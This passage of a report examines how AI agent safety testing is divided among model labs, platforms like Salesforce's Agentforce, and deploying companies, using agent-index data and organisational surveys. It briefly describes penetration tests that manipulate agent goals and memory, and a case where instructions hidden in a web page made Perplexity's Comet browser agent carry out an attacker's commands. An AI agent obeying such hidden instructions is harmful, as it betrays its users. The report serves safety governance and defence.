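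|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The total may slightly exaggerate the problem, because a blank under "known incidents" can mean that an agent had none. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents. If the other 22 all count as blanks, leaving out that field lowers the total only from 56% to 54%.

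Test results are missing most often. The makers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and 23 agents have no information about outside testing. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft report most fully on safety. Anthropic's Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus have information in one each.

Enterprise platforms describe safety mainly as compliance and data security. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lists controls on its trust page that stop model providers from keeping customers' data or training on it. These controls protect privacy, but they don't show whether someone could trick a HubSpot agent into sending a fraudulent email. Many companies give AI duties to privacy teams, which have a similar emphasis on data.

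Nine of the 30 agents have no documented guardrails. Consumer products more often have them built in, while builder platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce's Agentforce and OpenAI's AgentKit mostly offer optional ones that customers set up themselves. OpenAI, for example, publishes detailed safety tests for ChatGPT Agent but leaves much of the guardrail work to businesses that build with AgentKit. Those businesses have to choose the guardrails and check that they work, and OpenAI's job ads can't show whether anyone there does.

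The labs' lead in testing agents, as opposed to models, is also smaller than it looks. Staufer and colleagues list four agents as having their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But for Claude Code's safety evaluations, they cite the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the model it runs on. Other companies' agents can run on the same model without getting credit for Anthropic's tests.

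In the University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer describes a "widening gap between the pace of deployment and the pace of safety evaluation". The index is good evidence of a gap in disclosure, but it doesn't measure how much companies test in private.

### One agent from lab to customer

Three companies can divide the testing of an agent built with Agentforce. Suppose a shoe retailer uses Agentforce to build one that looks up orders and issues refunds.

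Testing starts with the company that made the model. Salesforce's *Supported Models* lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the retailer could use Claude Opus 4.5 for some of its agent's actions. Anthropic's system card for that model covers misuse of agents and includes a red-teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These tests can show how well the model resists attacks in general, but they don't cover the retailer's refund tool, which Anthropic has never seen.

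The AI Agent Index's entry for *Agentforce*, Salesforce's agent platform, lists "None found" for the risks evaluated, internal safety evaluations and outside testing. Yet Salesforce had already described such work in a voluntary report to the OECD, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). According to the report, its security staff carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses, on Agentforce. They try to manipulate an agent's goals, corrupt its memory and exploit several agents working together.

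Salesforce had completed 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises on its generative AI products by September 2024, when it released Agentforce. In one project with a partner, it reduced the share of biased outputs from 69% to 4%. The company names teams for ethical review, testing and product security but doesn't say how many people work in them. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) confirms a penetration test of Agentforce dated October 2025 but doesn't give the findings.

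A company marked "None found" can therefore have dedicated safety staff and run regular tests. But Salesforce is describing its own work, and its report gives too little detail for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests were.

The retailer's own tests come last. In its training course *Trust Your Agents*, Salesforce tells customers to test their agents before launch. They can write up to 1,000 questions per test, with the responses they expect, and check which actions the agent chooses. The course mentions harmful outputs as a concern, but its sample question asks for a list of open sales opportunities. The retailer could also test whether someone can get a refund for another person's order, if an employee thinks to try it.

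| Company | Documented testing | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agent misuse and a red-teaming benchmark | Agentforce and the retailer's tools, data and permissions |
| Salesforce | Penetration tests and red-teaming | Mistakes in each customer's own agent |
| Retailer | Salesforce provides testing tools and instructions, but customers' use of them isn't documented | The model's training and internal workings |

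The retailer's tests matter because they can catch mistakes in its own settings. Agentforce separates public actions, which anyone may request, from private ones, and Salesforce advises customers to verify a person's identity before allowing private actions. If the retailer makes order lookup public by mistake, a stranger could get a customer's address. Anthropic and Salesforce couldn't have found this mistake before launch because it exists only in the retailer's agent. The protections in Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, such as masking sensitive data and detecting toxic language, might not prevent the disclosure either.

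The index covers only agent products and their makers, so it can't show how many retailers or banks test the agents they build. It also excludes agents designed for a single field and could miss documents that aren't in English or Mandarin.

### What builders of agents say in surveys

In one small sample, 61% of AI engineer ads mentioned evaluation, but teams that build agents often test them informally. Pan and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, which often reveal a problem only after users have run into it.

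People still check much of what these agents do. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% of the agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene. Frequent human checks can prevent harm even without a formal safety test, but a busy reviewer may approve a bad action out of habit.

There are fewer figures on red-teaming. Datacentre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* reports an industry survey in which 33% of developers and quality-assurance professionals used red-teaming. That is a share of individuals, so it doesn't show how many companies have a red team.

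### What organisations that use AI say

The best survey of AI users is Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the Australian government sponsored. In April and May 2025, the research firm surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI at organisations with at least 20 employees. All the organisations were using AI or introducing it.

| Practice | Share of organisations |
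|---|---|
| Regular, rigorous testing | 34% |
| Safety risk assessments | 33% |
| A committee for AI risk or governance | 33% |
| Clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 25% |
| Oversight measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% |
| Checking vendors' performance claims | 21% |

More organisations test their AI than have designated roles for its responsible use. Even if every organisation with such a role tested regularly, 9% of all organisations, or about a quarter of those that test, would be testing without one. A company with no safety job titles may therefore still test its systems. However, the survey question covers testing that models "perform consistently", which could mean only quality evaluation.

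The low rate of checking vendors' claims, 21%, is a problem for companies that rely on a lab or platform vendor for safety. The rate among those companies may be higher, because the 21% includes organisations that don't use third-party models or models with hidden workings.

Organisations also tend to rate their own testing generously. In the same survey, 54% gave themselves at least 8 out of 10 for rigorous, regular testing, but only 34% said they did it. At least a fifth therefore gave themselves a high score without reporting such testing.

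A later set of results, Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, covers nearly 250 organisations that chose to complete an online self-assessment. Of these, 45% had a risk or governance committee, but only 17% had oversight measures suited to autonomous systems, and only 20% had robust processes to detect new risks after launch.

Fifth Quadrant suggests that the two surveys support each other because their average scores for responsible AI were 43 and 44 out of 100. But the samples were quite different. The least mature group made up 17% of organisations in the first survey and 31% in the second, and the most mature group made up 12% and then 21%. The increase in committees from 33% to 45% may therefore come from who responded, so it isn't good evidence of a trend.

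A 2026 poll by the professional body ISACA asked whether organisations could stop a faulty AI system. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, while 56% didn't know how long a shutdown would take. The European part of the poll covered 681 professionals in February (ISACA, 2026). Some respondents may not know about a process that colleagues maintain, so the true share could be above 12%, but it would have to be several times higher for most organisations to have tested whether they can shut down an AI system.

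### Should labs or deployers do the work?

The best argument for concentrating safety work at the labs is that one improvement to a model can protect many companies at once. Most of the 30 agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and a trick makes it break its rules in 2% of attempts. If the lab retrains the model and lowers that to 0.5%, the trick will succeed a quarter as often at all 1,000 companies. Without that retraining, each company would have to build its own defence.

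Deployers also can't retrain a lab's closed model or inspect how it works. Some tests need experts in subjects such as biological weapons, and it would be wasteful for every retailer to hire one. Staufer and colleagues add that reliance on a few models could make evaluation easier because evaluators can concentrate on those models.

A mistake at a lab can affect every company that uses its model, and companies get the lab's improvements only when they switch to the new version. Salesforce's list of models still includes GPT-4o alongside much newer ones. Switching to a safer model can also create more testing work for deployers. When a model is retired, Salesforce sends requests to a replacement and advises customers to test each part of their application with it.

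Deployers need their own tests because an agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies and found that the same model's score varied by 11 to 15 points out of 100 depending on which agent product used it. Those scores measured performance on business tasks, but the software around a model can also affect safety. For example, security researchers found in 2025 that instructions hidden in a web page could make Perplexity's Comet browser agent carry out an attacker's commands. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet.

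The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, also treats safety as involving more than the model. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) covers guardrails, tools and the software that connects them to the model, and is meant for deployers and users as well as developers.

A lab can't fully protect the retailer's agent. If the retailer set it up to issue refunds without checking who is asking, an attacker can get one without using a trick. Lowering the trick's success rate from 2% to 0.5% wouldn't prevent this.

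The main objection to leaving this work to deployers is that thousands of small companies can't each employ a red team, and many would duplicate each other's tests. Platform vendors could do some of the work for them. If Salesforce required an identity check for refunds by default, every retailer on Agentforce would be safer without hiring anyone. But a vendor can't anticipate every tool its customers will connect or every rule they will write.

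Labs are best placed to fix failures that appear in many companies' agents, while deployers have to fix those caused by their own data or permissions. Both need to work on prompt injection. A lab can train its model to resist hidden instructions, and a retailer can cap refunds to limit the damage if its agent follows such instructions anyway.

How much safety staff a deployer needs therefore depends mainly on how many agents it runs and what they can do. An agent that drafts replies for employees to check may need only an afternoon of testing, while one that issues refunds without review may need new tests after every change to its model, tools or permissions. None of these surveys compares companies by how much their agents can do, so they can't show whether the companies with the riskiest agents are the ones that test them.
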